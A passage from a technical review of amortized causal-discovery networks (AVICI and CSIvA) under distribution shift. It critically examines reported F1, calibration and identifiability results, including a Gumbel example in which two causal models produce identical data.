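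$$\min_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_{D}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(G\mid D)\,\big\|\,q(G; f_\phi(D))\big)$$

Nobody can compute the posterior for a realistic simulator, but AVICI can still minimise the divergence from it. The divergence is the average of $\log p(G\mid D)$ minus the average of $\log q(G; f_\phi(D))$, and only the second term depends on the network. Maximising the log-probability of the true graph therefore minimises the divergence. This needs only pairs of tables and graphs from the simulator, so AVICI can learn from simulators whose probabilities have no usable formula.

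For some domains, Lorch and colleagues add a penalty against cycles. It equals the largest absolute eigenvalue of the matrix of predicted arrow probabilities, which is zero exactly when the arrows with nonzero probability form no cycle. The penalty can discourage correct predictions, because when the data don't determine the direction of an arrow between two variables, the correct output is 0.5 each way, which gives a penalty of 0.5.

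Inside the network, every entry of the table becomes a vector, together with a flag for whether an experimenter set that variable in that row. Eight layers then update the vectors by *attention*, an operation that combines information from many entries using weights computed from the entries themselves. Each layer works first across the variables in a row and then across the rows in a column. As a result, shuffling the rows leaves the prediction unchanged, and reordering the columns only reorders it. The network then takes the maximum over rows and computes two vectors for each variable, $u_i$ for its role as a cause and $v_i$ for its role as an effect. The probability of an arrow from *i* to *j* is

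$$\theta_{ij} = \sigma(\tau\, u_i\cdot v_j + b),$$

where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and training sets $\tau$ and $b$.

Lorch and colleagues train three such networks, one per domain, on tables with 2 to 50 variables and 200 rows. About half of the training tables include 50 rows from interventions, in which the simulator sets one variable to a chosen value. The main tests use 30 variables and 1,000 rows, half of them from interventions when a test includes any. Even the "unshifted" test tables therefore have five times as many rows as the training tables, but this does little harm because predictions keep improving well beyond 200 rows.

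### Linear and Fourier domains

Two of the domains are structural causal models, one with linear mechanisms and one with random Fourier features. They use the same graphs, noise and interventions.

| Component | Training | Fully shifted test |
|---|---|---|
| Graph family | Erdős–Rényi; scale-free with attachment power 1 | Watts–Strogatz; stochastic block model; geometric; scale-free with attachment power 0.5 or 1.5 |
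| Size of linear weights | 1 to 3 | 0.5 to 2, or 2 to 4 |
| Fourier length scale | 7 to 10 | 5 to 8, or 8 to 12 |
| Fourier output scale | 10 to 20 | 8 to 12, or 18 to 22 |
| Noise | Gaussian, standard deviation 0.2 to 2 | Laplace or Cauchy, with a spread that depends on the causes |
| Size of values set by interventions | 1 to 3 | 1 to 5 |

The attachment power controls how strongly new nodes in a scale-free graph prefer well-connected ones. Since the four shifted graph types are equally common, about a quarter of the shifted graphs come from a family used in training, with a new value of this parameter. The geometric graphs differ from the training graphs in density as well as shape. Two random points in a unit square are within the listed radius of 0.1 about 3 percent of the time, so a geometric graph with 30 variables has only about 13 arrows. The Erdős–Rényi training graphs average 30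 to 90 arrows at that size. A lower score on geometric graphs could therefore come from their sparsity.

The mechanism shift changes the parameters but keeps the function class, and the shifted parameter ranges overlap with the training ranges. If the two options in each row of the table are equally likely, about 42 percent of the linear weights, 58 percent of the length scales and half of the output scales fall outside the training ranges.

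These parameter changes also affect how hard the tables are. Lorch and colleagues standardise every column to mean 0 and variance 1, so that differences in variance can't reveal the causal order. A larger weight then only increases the share of the effect's variance that the cause explains. If the cause and the noise both have variance 1, that share is 20 percent at a weight of 0.5 and 94 percent at a weight of 4. A variable with no parents varies only through its noise, and over such a short range a function with a length scale of 7 to 10 is nearly straight. With Gaussian noise, arrows out of these variables are therefore hard to orient. Shorter length scales add curvature, so part of the mechanism shift may make the task easier.

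The noise shift changes the noise family and makes the spread depend on the causes through the random function $h_j(x) = \log(1+e^{g_j(x)})$, where $g_j$ is a random Fourier function. No test includes Laplace noise of constant spread or Gaussian noise of varying spread, so the results can't separate the effect of heavy tails from that of varying spread.

Cauchy noise combined with standardisation also makes a whole column look unlike any in the Gaussian training tables. Among 1,000 draws from a standard Cauchy distribution, the largest is typically around 900 in absolute value. Dividing the column by its standard deviation then shrinks an ordinary value of 1 to about 0.03. Nearly all the rows end up close to zero, and the network has to find the relationship among them.

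The last row of the table lists a fourth shift that the labels "graph", "mechanism" and "noise" don't cover. In the fully shifted setting, interventions set variables to values outside the training range.

### Gene networks from SERGIO

The third domain uses SERGIO (Dibaeinia and Sinha, 2020), a simulator of gene activity in single cells. SERGIO first simulates each gene's activity as a random process that settles into a steady state. Genes with no causes in the graph, called master regulators, have constant production rates, and every other gene's production rate depends nonlinearly on the activity of its parents. A *cell type* is one set of production rates for the master regulators. Each row of data represents one cell and is a snapshot of the process at a random time. SERGIO then adds the kinds of errors that real sequencing machines produce: a few genes with unusually high readings,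 total counts that differ between cells, many readings lost and recorded as zero, and random counting error.

To shift the graphs, Lorch and colleagues replace the random training graphs with pieces of the known gene networks of the bacterium *E. coli* (1,565 genes) and the yeast *S. cerevisiae* (4,441 genes). They build each piece by starting from a random gene and adding neighbours that preserve the network's division into modules. They also change the simulator settings, raising the number of cell types from 5 to 10, moving the decay rates from 0.7–0.9 to either 0.5 or 1.5, and moving the coefficient that controls how sharply a gene responds from about 2 to either 1.5 or 2.5. Most *E. coli* genes either mainly activate or mainly repress the genes they control, and the shifted tables reproduce this pattern.

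The final shift changes the measurement errors, using values that Dibaeinia and Sinha calibrated on real datasets from different sequencing technologies. "Noise" here means only measurement error, which is narrower than its meaning in the other two domains. Random variation within the cell is a simulator setting, so it shifts earlier, together with the mechanism.

Interventions in this domain are gene knockouts, which set a gene's production rate to zero. They cover all 30 genes, whereas interventions in the linear and Fourier domains cover a random half of the variables. The 500 interventional rows therefore provide about 17 rows per knocked-out gene, compared with about 33 per target in the other domains.

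### Scores before and after

Lorch and colleagues first add the shifts one after another and plot the average scores over 15 tables at each stage, without printing the values. The scores hardly worsen in the linear domain, and every predicted graph remains free of cycles in the linear and Fourier domains. AUPRC and AUROC worsen less than the scores that require a cut-off at 0.5, so the shifts damage the ranking of arrows less than the decision about which arrows to report.

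Printed figures for the two ends of the sequence come from a separate benchmark on 30 tables per domain. These are the F1 scores with interventional data:

| Domain | Unshifted | Fully shifted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.948 | 0.819 | −0.129 |
| Fourier | 0.927 | 0.707 | −0.220 |
| Gene networks | 0.316 | 0.338 | +0.022 |

The loss in the linear domain is larger than "hardly any" suggests. The shortfall from a perfect F1 grows about three and a half times, from 0.052 to 0.181, compared with fourfold in the Fourier domain. The structural intervention distance (SID) counts the ordered pairs of variables for which the predicted graph can give a wrong forecast of an intervention's effect. In a larger test on 100 Fourier tables, it rises from 65 to 222 of 870 pairs, or from 7 percent to about a quarter.

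F1 also varies widely between tables in the Fourier domain. The shifted mean of 0.707 has a standard error of 0.06 over 30 tables, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.33, compared with about 0.11 in the linear domain. Since F1 can't exceed 1, the network must do very badly on some Fourier tables and almost perfectly on others. A user with a single new table would want to know which kinds of table the network fails on, but the averages pool four types of graph, several parameter ranges and two noise families.

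The gene networks are the exception because their score rises. Lorch and colleagues explain that AVICI is better at predicting arrows next to genes with many connections, and that such hubs are common in the two biological networks but not in Erdős–Rényi graphs. This is plausible but incomplete, because the training data for this domain also include scale-free graphs, which do have hubs. Hub arrows would then be familiar, easy to predict and more common in the test graphs, so the rise would reflect an easier task. The rise may also be due to chance, since the shifted score has a standard error of 0.06, nearly three times the rise.

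### What the untrained methods reveal

The same benchmark includes untrained methods, which can serve as controls. Some use only observational data. Others can also use interventions, including GIES, which extends the GES search to interventional data. DAG-GNN, GraN-DAG and DCDI fit neural networks to one table at a time, and IGSP searches over causal orders with the help of independence tests. On fully shifted tables the F1 scores are:

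| Method | Linear | Fourier | Gene networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Observational data only* | | | |
| GES | 0.548 | 0.285 | 0.058 |
| LiNGAM | 0.369 | 0.238 | 0.044 |
| PC | 0.338 | 0.421 | 0.061 |
| DAG-GNN | 0.154 | 0.221 | 0.078 |
| GraN-DAG | 0.200 | 0.476 | 0.073 |
| AVICI | 0.672 | 0.618 | 0.000 |
| *With interventions* | | | |
| GIES | 0.736 | 0.338 | 0.092 |
| IGSP | 0.559 | 0.407 | 0.057 |
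| DCDI | 0.327 | 0.409 | 0.075 |
| AVICI | 0.819 | 0.707 | 0.338 |

AVICI has the highest score everywhere except on gene networks without interventions, even though the comparison favours some of its competitors. Lorch and colleagues tuned every baseline on separate tables from each domain, and when a method left an edge undirected, they gave the edge its correct direction if it was in the true graph. AVICI is therefore still the best choice among these methods under distribution shift, for linear and Fourier tables like the ones in the test.

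It is harder to establish how much of AVICI's loss is a failure to generalise. On linear data with interventions, GIES loses 0.206, falling from 0.942 to 0.736, while AVICI loses 0.129. The two methods are practically tied before the shift, and AVICI leads only after it. A training mismatch can't explain GIES's loss. The standard version of GIES scores graphs as linear models with Gaussian noise, and the shifted noise badly violates that assumption. But the shifted tables may also be harder, which could explain AVICI's loss too.

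By contrast, LiNGAM's F1 on observational linear data rises from 0.161 to 0.369 under the full shift. This is probably because LiNGAM needs non-Gaussian noise to identify the graph, and the noise is Gaussian in the unshifted linear data but non-Gaussian after the shift. The spread of the shifted noise still depends on the causes, which violates LiNGAM's assumption of independent noise and may be why its score remains modest. This explanation is an inference from comparing the two sets of results, and other parts of the shift, such as the new weights and sparser graphs, could also contribute.

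If the reading is right, the noise shift makes parts of the linear task solvable that were impossible before. A network trained on Laplace and Cauchy tables could learn to orient arrows that the original network could only guess at. The unshifted score would then be the wrong ceiling for the shifted tables. GIES suggests that the attainable score fell, while LiNGAM suggests that it rose, at least for observational data. Only a network trained on the shifted generator could settle this, and Lorch and colleagues did not train one for the 2022 paper.

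### Exchanging the function class

In an additional experiment that goes beyond parameter changes, Lorch and colleagues give the linear network Fourier tables and the Fourier network linear tables, while keeping all the other shifts. On observational data, the two matched combinations score 0.672 and 0.618, as in the benchmark, while the two mismatched combinations score 0.273 and 0.191.

This forms a two-by-two design, with the training class as one factor and the test class as the other. Let *L* stand for linear and *F* for Fourier, and let $S(L\to F)$ be the score of the linear network on Fourier tables. The average advantage of a match is

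$$\tfrac12\big[S(L\to L)+S(F\to F)-S(L\to F)-S(F\to L)\big] = \tfrac12(0.672+0.618-0.273-0.191) \approx 0.41.$$

Each class appears in the contrast once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign as the training class, and likewise as the test class. If Fourier tables are harder for every network by a constant amount, that amount cancels. If one training set is generally less informative than the other, that effect cancels too. This leaves the interaction between training class and test class, which measures whether a network does better on the class it was trained for.

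The loss of 0.41 is nearly twice the loss of 0.22 in the Fourier domain under the full set of shifts, although the 0.22 comes from tests with interventions. The 0.41 is also in addition to any loss from unfamiliar graphs, parameters and noise, which the matched networks already face. With the wrong function class, AVICI loses its lead over simpler methods, and both mismatched scores are below those of GES and PC in both kinds of table.

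The Fourier network's F1 on linear tables is below 0.28, which is somewhat surprising because some arrows in its training tables are nearly straight. A Fourier function with a very long length scale is practically linear. Tables in which every arrow is strongly linear, including those far from the root variables, evidently differ enough from the training tables for the network to do poorly. The experiment doesn't isolate which difference matters most, and it includes no intermediate function class.

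### Calibration without a usable graph

A predictor that loses accuracy under shift might still be safe to use if its probabilities became less confident at the same time. A predictor is *calibrated* if, among all the arrows to which it gives a probability of 0.3, about 30 percent exist, and likewise for every other probability. To measure departures from this, Lorch and colleagues sort the predicted probabilities into ten equal intervals and compute the *expected calibration error*:

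$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10}\frac{|S_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{observed share in } S_m - \text{mean prediction in } S_m\big|$$

Here $S_m$ is the set of possible arrows whose predicted probability falls in interval *m*, and *N* is the total number of possible arrows. Lower values are better. For baselines that output only a single graph, the paper refits the method to resampled rows and counts how often each arrow appears.

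On fully shifted observational tables, AVICI's error is 0.013 in the linear domain, 0.024 in the Fourier domain and 0.018 for gene networks, lower than that of every baseline. This is encouraging, since the training objective guarantees correct probabilities only for tables from the training generator. But on the same kind of gene-network tables, AVICI has an F1 of 0.000, and its SID of about 642 is the worst of any method.

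Both results are possible because the graphs are sparse. In the earlier example, 60 of 870 possible arrows are true, or 6.9 percent. A network that gives every possible arrow a probability of 0.069, whatever the data, has a calibration error of zero. One that gives every arrow 0.05 has an error of 0.019, almost the value AVICI gets on gene networks. Neither exceeds the cut-off of 0.5, so both predict an empty graph and have an F1 of zero. Even a network that gives every arrow a probability of zero has an error of only 0.069, close to that of several baselines.

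Interventions raise AVICI's F1 on gene networks from 0.000 to 0.338, but its calibration error also rises slightly, from 0.018 to 0.024. Choosing between the two sets of predictions by calibration alone would favour the one with no correct arrows. Lorch and colleagues report AUROC and AUPRC values clearly above chance for the predictions without interventions, while the classical methods are close to random. Someone looking for a few promising gene pairs could therefore still use AVICI's ranking of the pairs, but not the graph it predicts.

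A network that falls back on the average arrow density of its training graphs stays calibrated only while the test graphs are about as dense. If the density doubled from 0.069 to 0.138, a constant prediction of 0.069 would have a calibration error of 0.069 instead of zero.

### How far "highly robust" holds

Lorch and colleagues conclude that their models are "highly robust to distributional shift" and could be useful outside the domains they studied. The benchmark supports a comparative version of this claim. On unfamiliar graphs, parameters and noise, a trained network still beats methods designed for causal discovery, and on linear data its performance drops less than that of GIES. "Highly robust" fits the linear network best. It seems too strong for the Fourier network, whose shortfall increases fourfold and whose results vary widely between tables. Neither network is robust to a change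 of function class, which is probably the part of the simulator that a scientist with real measurements knows least about.

The size and training of the network also affect the result. In the Fourier domain, Lorch and colleagues compare several versions of AVICI on 100 interventional tables of each kind:

| Version | AUPRC, unshifted | AUPRC, fully shifted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.635 | 0.242 |
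| 2 layers | 0.825 | 0.400 |
| 4 layers | 0.937 | 0.566 |
| 8 layers, 100,000 training steps | 0.955 | 0.589 |
| 8 layers, 300,000 training steps | 0.972 | 0.650 |

Going from four layers to eight adds 0.035 to the score on unshifted tables and 0.084 on shifted ones. Tripling the number of training steps adds 0.017 and 0.061, respectively. A researcher who watched only the unshifted score would have stopped early, since it was already close to its maximum of 1. No version shows signs of fitting the training generator so closely that shifted performance gets worse, but even the best one loses about a third of its score on shifted tables.

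The design of the attention layers matters more than their number. Versions that attend only across variables or only across rows score 0.552 and 0.256, respectively, on unshifted tables, and no more than 0.209 on shifted ones. Using a more complicated formula to turn pairs of vectors into arrow probabilities makes no significant difference on either kind of table.

Adding layers and training longer do not remove the mismatch between training and test data. The team later released a checkpoint for general use that was trained on both function classes and on the shifted graphs and noise, so the 2022 tests no longer show how that model performs on unfamiliar data.

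## CSIvA on two variables: unseen function types and unseen noise

Changing the function class hurt AVICI's performance more than all the other shifts combined. But with 30 variables, a drop in F1 combines errors about which variables are connected with errors about the direction of the arrows. Montagna and colleagues removed the first kind of error by studying two variables joined by one arrow, so the network only had to predict the arrow's direction. They used CSIvA, which Ke and colleagues had introduced in 2022, reporting much more favourable results from their own shift tests.

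CSIvA stands for "causal structure induction via attention". Like AVICI, it alternates attention between the variables in a row and the rows in a column. Unlike AVICI, it predicts the cells of the output grid one after another, and each prediction depends on the earlier ones:

$$\hat p(A\mid D)=\prod_{l=1}^{d^2}\hat p(A_l\mid A_1,\dots,A_{l-1},D)$$

Here $A_l$ is 1 if the arrow in cell *l* exists and 0 if it doesn't. The difference matters when the data don't determine an arrow's direction. AVICI's best output is then a probability of 0.5 for each direction. Because it treats the arrows as independent, it also gives a probability of 0.25 to no arrow and 0.25 to both. CSIvA can give each direction 0.5 and rule out the other two cases.

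### The original tests: graph density and a Dirichlet parameter

Ke and colleagues used Erdős–Rényi graphs of seven variables, each taking one of three values. They varied the graphs' density, with an average of one, two or three neighbours per variable, and the parameter α of a Dirichlet distribution. The generator draws a variable's probabilities from this distribution for each combination of its parents' values. A small α puts most of the probability on one value, so the parents nearly determine the outcome, while a large α makes the probabilities more even, so the parents' values predict the outcome less well.

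For both properties, Ke and colleagues trained a network at every setting and tested it at every setting. These are the average Hamming distances for α, on graphs with one neighbour per variable:

| Tested on | Trained on α = 0.1 | Trained on α = 0.25 | Trained on α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| α = 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| α = 0.5 | 1.80 | 0.71 | 0.35 |

The diagonal shows how each network performs on the kind of data it was trained on, a control that the AVICI tests lacked. The network trained on α = 0.1 makes 0.31 errors on tables with that value and 1.80 on tables with α = 0.5. A network trained on α = 0.5 makes 0.35 errors on the latter, so the harder task accounts for 0.04 of the increase and the failure to generalise for 1.45. An empty graph would score 3.5, so a fivefold change in one parameter raises the network's error to about half that of an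 empty graph.

The effect of a shift in graph density also depends on its direction. When a random neural network generates the probabilities, a CSIvA model trained on graphs with one neighbour per variable makes 5.0 errors on graphs with three, compared with 2.8 for a model trained on three. On graphs with one neighbour, a model trained on three makes 1.3 errors, compared with 1.2 for a model trained on one. A model trained on two neighbours makes only 0.9 errors on these sparsest graphs, which shows that training on the test distribution doesn't always give the best achievable performance.

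Ke and colleagues describe CSIvA as "robust to train-test distribution shifts". They found no single α that worked best everywhere, and chose two neighbours and α = 0.25 as a compromise for their later training data. With those settings, CSIvA had distances of 3 on data simulated from the published Asia network, 5 on Sachs and 10 on Child, where an empty graph scores 8, 17 and 25. Their claim of robustness is reasonable for moderate changes of a parameter, but they didn't change the kind of mechanism when they tested density and α.

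The tables also made the causal direction easier to find, because 80 percent of the rows came from interventions. If setting *X* changes *Y* but setting *Y* does not change *X*, then *X* causes *Y*, whatever function connects them. A network that has learned this rule can apply it to a new mechanism. Without interventions, the only evidence about the direction between two variables is in the shape of the function and the noise, which a shift test changes.

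### One arrow and no interventions

Montagna and colleagues first released their study in May 2024, and the current version appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* on 18 December 2025. In each dataset, either *X* causes *Y* or *Y* causes *X*. The mechanism is linear, nonlinear with added noise, or post-nonlinear. Linear slopes have absolute values between 0.5 and 3, since weaker effects would be hard to detect.

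The noise comes from one of several standard families, such as the uniform, exponential and Gumbel distributions, or from a family the paper calls "mlp". The generator makes mlp noise by passing Gaussian draws through a small neural network with random weights, so each table can have its own noise distribution. In the main tests, linear data never have Gaussian noise, because it would then be impossible to determine the causal direction from the data.

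Each network trains on 15,000 datasets of 1,500 points. Montagna and colleagues train every configuration three times, with new starting weights and new data, and test each network on 1,500 further datasets of the same size. Like Lorch and colleagues, they standardise all variables. Each graph has a single arrow, so the average Hamming distance is the error rate. Random guessing would score 0.5 on average, give or take about 0.025 over 1,500 datasets.

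Before any shift was introduced, most of the networks had error rates close to zero on new data from the training generator, which showed that they had learned the task. On linear data, the networks did about as well as DirectLiNGAM, a version of LiNGAM. On nonlinear data, they did about as well as NoGAM, a method for nonlinear additive-noise models. Poor training therefore can't explain their results under distribution shift.

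To test the mechanism shift, Montagna and colleagues trained one network per mechanism type, with mlp noise in both training and testing. Networks performed close to chance on types absent from their training data, with an error of about 0.5 on linear and nonlinear test data. One plausible reason is that the evidence for the causal direction differs between mechanism types. In linear data with non-Gaussian noise, one can fit a straight line in each direction and find the direction in which the leftover error is independent of the predictor. If the true relationship is curved, the leftover error usually depends on the predictor in both directions, so the comparison no longer identifies the cause.

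The noise shift test kept the mechanism type and replaced mlp noise with the standard families. Some networks transferred well to some of these families and poorly to others, and no obvious rule predicted which. Montagna and colleagues repeated the tests with functions drawn from a Gaussian process, a distribution over smooth curves, instead of random neural networks. The mechanism shift was as harmful as before, and new noise was generally harmful too, except in post-nonlinear data. Training on varied mlp noise was evidently not enough to prepare a network for other kinds of noise.

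A network has an error rate of 0.5 if it gives both directions a probability of 0.5, but also if it always gives one direction a probability of 1 and is wrong half the time. A scientist could safely use the first network, since its output would show that it had not identified the direction.

### Two models, one distribution

Montagna and colleagues also constructed a case in which failure is unavoidable. It uses the Gumbel distribution, a skewed distribution with density $e^{-x-e^{-x}}$. Let *X* and *N* be independent Gumbel variables and let *X* cause *Y* through a linear mechanism:

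$$Y=-X+N$$

The noise is non-Gaussian, so within the class of linear models the direction is identifiable. Multiplying the density of *X* by the density of the noise at $y+x$ gives the joint density

$$p(x,y)=e^{-x-e^{-x}}\cdot e^{-(x+y)-e^{-(x+y)}}=\exp\!\big(-2x-y-e^{-x}(1+e^{-y})\big).$$

Now let *Y* be the cause. Draw it from the logistic distribution, with density $e^{-y}/(1+e^{-y})^2$, and let

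$$X=\log(1+e^{-Y})+\tilde N,$$

where $\tilde N$ is independent of *Y* and has density $e^{-2n-e^{-n}}$. The function is a smooth bend, close to $-y$ for very negative *y* and nearly flat for large positive *y*. The joint density of this model is

$$\frac{e^{-y}}{(1+e^{-y})^2}\cdot(1+e^{-y})^2\,e^{-2x}\exp\!\big(-e^{-x}(1+e^{-y})\big).$$

The two factors of $(1+e^{-y})^2$ cancel and leave the density of the linear model. A linear model in which *X* causes *Y* and a nonlinear model in which *Y* causes *X* therefore produce data with the same distribution, so no number of rows can distinguish them.

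A CSIvA network trained only on the linear model, or only on the nonlinear one, finds the correct direction in new data from the same model. When Montagna and colleagues trained a network on equal shares of data from both models, its error was higher, at about 0.5.

Bayes' rule explains all three results. As Ke and colleagues showed, training pushes the network towards the probability of each graph under the generator. If a share π of the training data comes from the linear model, that probability is

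$$p(X\to Y\mid D)=\frac{\pi\,p(D\mid X\to Y)}{\pi\,p(D\mid X\to Y)+(1-\pi)\,p(D\mid Y\to X)}=\pi,$$

because the two likelihoods are equal and cancel. With π = 1 the network is certain that *X* is the cause, with π = 0 it is certain of the opposite, and with π = 0.5 it can only guess. With π = 0.9, the ideal network would choose the linear model every time, whatever the data had come from. The certainty comes entirely from the choice of training data, and none of it from the table.

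### What a shift test can't hold against a network

The Gumbel example is also an extreme distribution shift. Training a network on the linear model and testing it on the nonlinear one changes the mechanism, the noise and the distribution of the cause, but leaves the distribution of the tables unchanged. The correct answer is reversed, so a network with an error of 0 on the linear model must have an error of 1 on the nonlinear model. For any predictor that always chooses one of the two directions, the two errors add up to 1, so no architecture, amount of data or training method can make it better than chance on both.

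The generator therefore acts as the assumption that makes the answer unique. In 2015, David Lopez-Paz and colleagues suggested that supervised learning could greatly reduce the need to work out by hand when a graph is identifiable. Montagna and colleagues' results contradict this for CSIvA, at least for data without interventions.

Qiao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *CDFM*, state the corresponding condition for a generator with many mechanism types. Given unlimited rows, the correct graph has the highest likelihood if no other graph can reproduce the data distribution with any mechanism in the generator. The condition applies to the whole collection of mechanisms. Linear models with non-Gaussian noise satisfy it on their own, but adding nonlinear additive-noise models breaks it, because of cases like the Gumbel one. Adding a mechanism type to make a predictor more general may therefore create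 new ties between graphs.

Linear models with Gaussian noise fail the condition even by themselves. Montagna and colleagues trained several networks on Gaussian-noise data with different shares of linear and nonlinear mechanisms, and none did better than chance on the linear test data. They also trained a network on linear Gaussian data alone and tested it on models whose direction is identifiable. Its error was about 0.5 on all of them. The training data contained no examples from which the network could learn to infer direction.

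An error near 0.5 on shifted data can thus have different causes. On linear Gaussian data, no method could do better. On the Gumbel data, a method can do better only by assuming in advance which kind of mechanism generated the data. In other cases, the direction is identifiable even when all the training and test models are considered together, but the network has not learned to find it. Only this last failure is evidence of fragility, and only this one can be fixed without giving up correct answers elsewhere.

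Researchers can't always determine from theory which case applies. One of the shift tests in *DAG-FM* (2026) uses a post-nonlinear mechanism whose noise also varies with the causes, and it is not known whether such models are identifiable. The network still recovers the graphs accurately, so the test tables must have contained usable information about direction. If it had failed, the result would have been hard to interpret.

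### How common are ties?

Montagna and colleagues prove that ties like the Gumbel one are exceptions among post-nonlinear models, a class in which they include linear and additive-noise models. If such ties were common, training on several mechanism types would be self-defeating.

Suppose that one distribution fits a model in each direction:

$$Y=f_2\big(f_1(X)+N_Y\big),\qquad X=g_2\big(g_1(Y)+N_X\big)$$

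The outer functions $f_2$ and $g_2$ are invertible, so one can undo them. This gives two new variables, $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$, which follow an ordinary additive-noise model in each direction:

$$\tilde Y=h_Y(\tilde X)+N_Y,\qquad \tilde X=h_X(\tilde Y)+N_X$$

where $h_Y$ applies $g_2$ and then $f_1$, and $h_X$ applies $f_2$ and then $g_1$. Let ξ be the logarithm of the density of $\tilde X$. Both models can hold only if ξ satisfies a differential equation of the form $\xi'''=G\,\xi''+H$, in which *G* and *H* depend only on $h_Y$ and the density of $N_Y$. Three numbers, the values of ξ and its first two derivatives at one point, then determine ξ everywhere. If $h_X$ is fixed as well, it determines the second derivative, and only two free numbers remain. The distributions that allow a tie therefore lie in a two-dimensional space, while the space of all continuous distributions is infinite-dimensional.

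This result generalises a theorem for additive-noise models that Patrik Hoyer and colleagues published in 2008. The space has one fewer dimension than in their theorem only because the new result also fixes the backward function, so the lower dimension doesn't mean that ties are rarer in the larger class.

A simulator can still produce distributions with no identifiable direction fairly often, because it chooses from a short list of function and noise types, not from all continuous distributions. If it chooses linear functions for half of its tables and, independently, Gaussian noise for a quarter of them, then one table in eight is linear and Gaussian, and its direction can't be identified. AVICI's linear training data, for example, all had Gaussian noise. The theorem also covers only exact ties, where two models fit equally well. With 1,500 rows, two models that fit almost equally well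 are nearly as hard to separate, and the theorem doesn't cover how often that happens. The experiments are better evidence of how common these near ties are.

### Training on mixtures

Montagna and colleagues trained networks on every pair of mechanism types and on all three together, again with mlp noise. They kept the total at 15,000 datasets, divided equally among the types, so each type in a pair had 7,500. On linear and nonlinear test data, the error fell from about 0.5 for networks trained on a single, different type to about 0.2 for those trained on several types. On post-nonlinear data it fell further.

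They then fixed the mechanism type and trained networks on a mixture of six noise families: beta, gamma, Gumbel, exponential, uniform and mlp. Errors were below 0.1 on every family except mlp, where the error was about 0.2 for nonlinear and post-nonlinear mechanisms. The higher error may be due to the variety within the mlp family, whose members differ more from one another than two uniform distributions do. It may also matter that mlp noise made up only a share of the training data.

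Mixed training could not have brought the error down to 0.2 if the shifted data had contained no clue to the direction, or if ties had been common in the mixture. Most of the earlier failures, by networks trained on one mechanism type, were therefore on problems that the same architecture could solve.

When Montagna and colleagues trained the mixed networks on 15,000 datasets of *each* type, the networks did about as well on every type as a network specialised in it, and better on post-nonlinear data. Cutting the training set to 10,000 or 5,000 datasets didn't noticeably reduce the benefit of mixing. With a mixed network, a user who has a table of unknown origin also doesn't need to decide which of three specialised networks to trust, a benefit that the error rates don't measure.

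It is harder to call the result robustness, because the test noise came from the same six families as the training mixture and was therefore within the training distribution. The network trained on all three mechanism types was likewise tested on types it had been trained on. Montagna and colleagues call the networks trained on mixed noise agnostic about the noise distribution. That claim is too strong for six families, and they acknowledge that the number of possible noise distributions is unlimited. A better test would train a network on five families and test it on the sixth. Success would show that the network had learned something more general than how to handle the families in its training data. Even training on every component may not be enough, as Deng and colleagues found with familiar components in new combinations.

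Montagna and colleagues also ran a small test on real data, which lie outside every simulator. They trained a network on all three mechanism types and all six noise families and applied it to pairs of measured variables. On 102 cause–effect pairs from the Tübingen collection and three pairs from a dataset on cars, it did better than the networks trained on one mechanism type. On nine pairs from the Sachs protein data and two from a toy dataset about rain and sprinklers, it did about as well as they did. Only the Tübingen result is based on a reasonable number of pairs, and even there an error rate has a standard error of about 0.05. Montagna and colleagues advise caution, but this test is the study's only evidence that training on a mixture helps with data from outside that mixture.

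The older methods handle a wider range of noise than the network but a narrower range of mechanisms. LiNGAM accepts any non-Gaussian noise but needs linear mechanisms, and NoGAM accepts any noise but needs nonlinear ones. A network trained on a mixture can cover linear, nonlinear and post-nonlinear mechanisms, but only for noise like that in its training data. In a comparison on simulated data, each older method did best where its assumptions held, sometimes outperforming the mixed network, while the mixed network did reasonably well everywhere.

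### From two variables to many

The study varies the mechanism and the noise separately, so it can't show whether the two shifts interact. There is also no graph family to shift, because the graphs have only two variables and, in the main experiments, always exactly one arrow. A supplementary test added pairs of independent variables, which CSIvA learned to recognise almost perfectly.

Montagna and colleagues argue that their findings extend to larger graphs, because a theorem by Peters and colleagues derives the identifiability of a whole additive-noise model from that of its connected pairs. The argument works for the limits of identifiability but is weaker for the failures to generalise. A larger graph can contain colliders, which leave a pattern of independences in the data whatever the functions are. A network that had learned to use this pattern could still orient some arrows after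 a mechanism shift, so two variables may be the hardest case for transfer. However, when the function class changed, AVICI scored below PC, which orients arrows using only such patterns. If AVICI had learned to use them at all, it used them less well than PC did.

The restriction to one architecture has a similar weakness. Montagna and colleagues defend it by noting that CSIvA, AVICI and related networks all approximate the same conditional distribution when data are unlimited. But this holds only for tables that the training generator can produce. Two networks can give the same outputs on those tables and still differ on all others, which are the ones a shift test uses. The Gumbel result applies to every architecture, but the error of 0.5 on unseen mechanisms was measured only on CSIvA.

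The paper also states that earlier work had disregarded the systematic analysis of unseen mechanisms and noise. The AVICI experiments had already included both kinds of shift two years before the paper's first version appeared, but they changed the noise only together with other components and did not establish which of the shifted tables had an identifiable answer. The new contribution of Montagna and colleagues is to change one component at a time where the theory of identifiability is well understood, so that a reader can tell an impossible task from a failure to generalise.

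## Deng and colleagues, 2026: familiar parts in unseen combinations

Montagna and colleagues found that a network copes with several mechanism types if its training data include all of them. They did not test whether a network that has seen each mechanism and each kind of noise separately can handle new combinations of them. Deng and colleagues tested this in May 2026 on graphs with ten variables, and also tested shifts in graph family, noise or mechanism alone. They retrained the network for every shift and kept the test tables the same. This avoids the main problem with the AVICI tests, in which the shifted tables may have been harder or easier than the unshifted ones.

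### Six kinds of test table

The test tables combine three mechanisms (linear, random Fourier features and Chebyshev polynomials) with two graph families (Erdős–Rényi and scale-free). The noise is uniform for linear mechanisms and Gaussian for the others, so the direction of the arrows is identifiable in all six settings. For each setting, Deng and colleagues trained one network on matching data and three more on data with one component changed. Every training set has 2,000 tables of 200 rows. The graph shift swaps the two graph families, and the other two shifts work as follows:

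| Test tables | Training data, noise shift | Training data, mechanism shift |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier, Gaussian noise | Fourier, uniform | Chebyshev, Gaussian |
| Linear, uniform noise | Linear, Laplace | Fourier, uniform |
| Chebyshev, Gaussian noise | Chebyshev, uniform | Fourier, Gaussian |

A fifth network trained on a mixture that contained every component but none of the test combinations.

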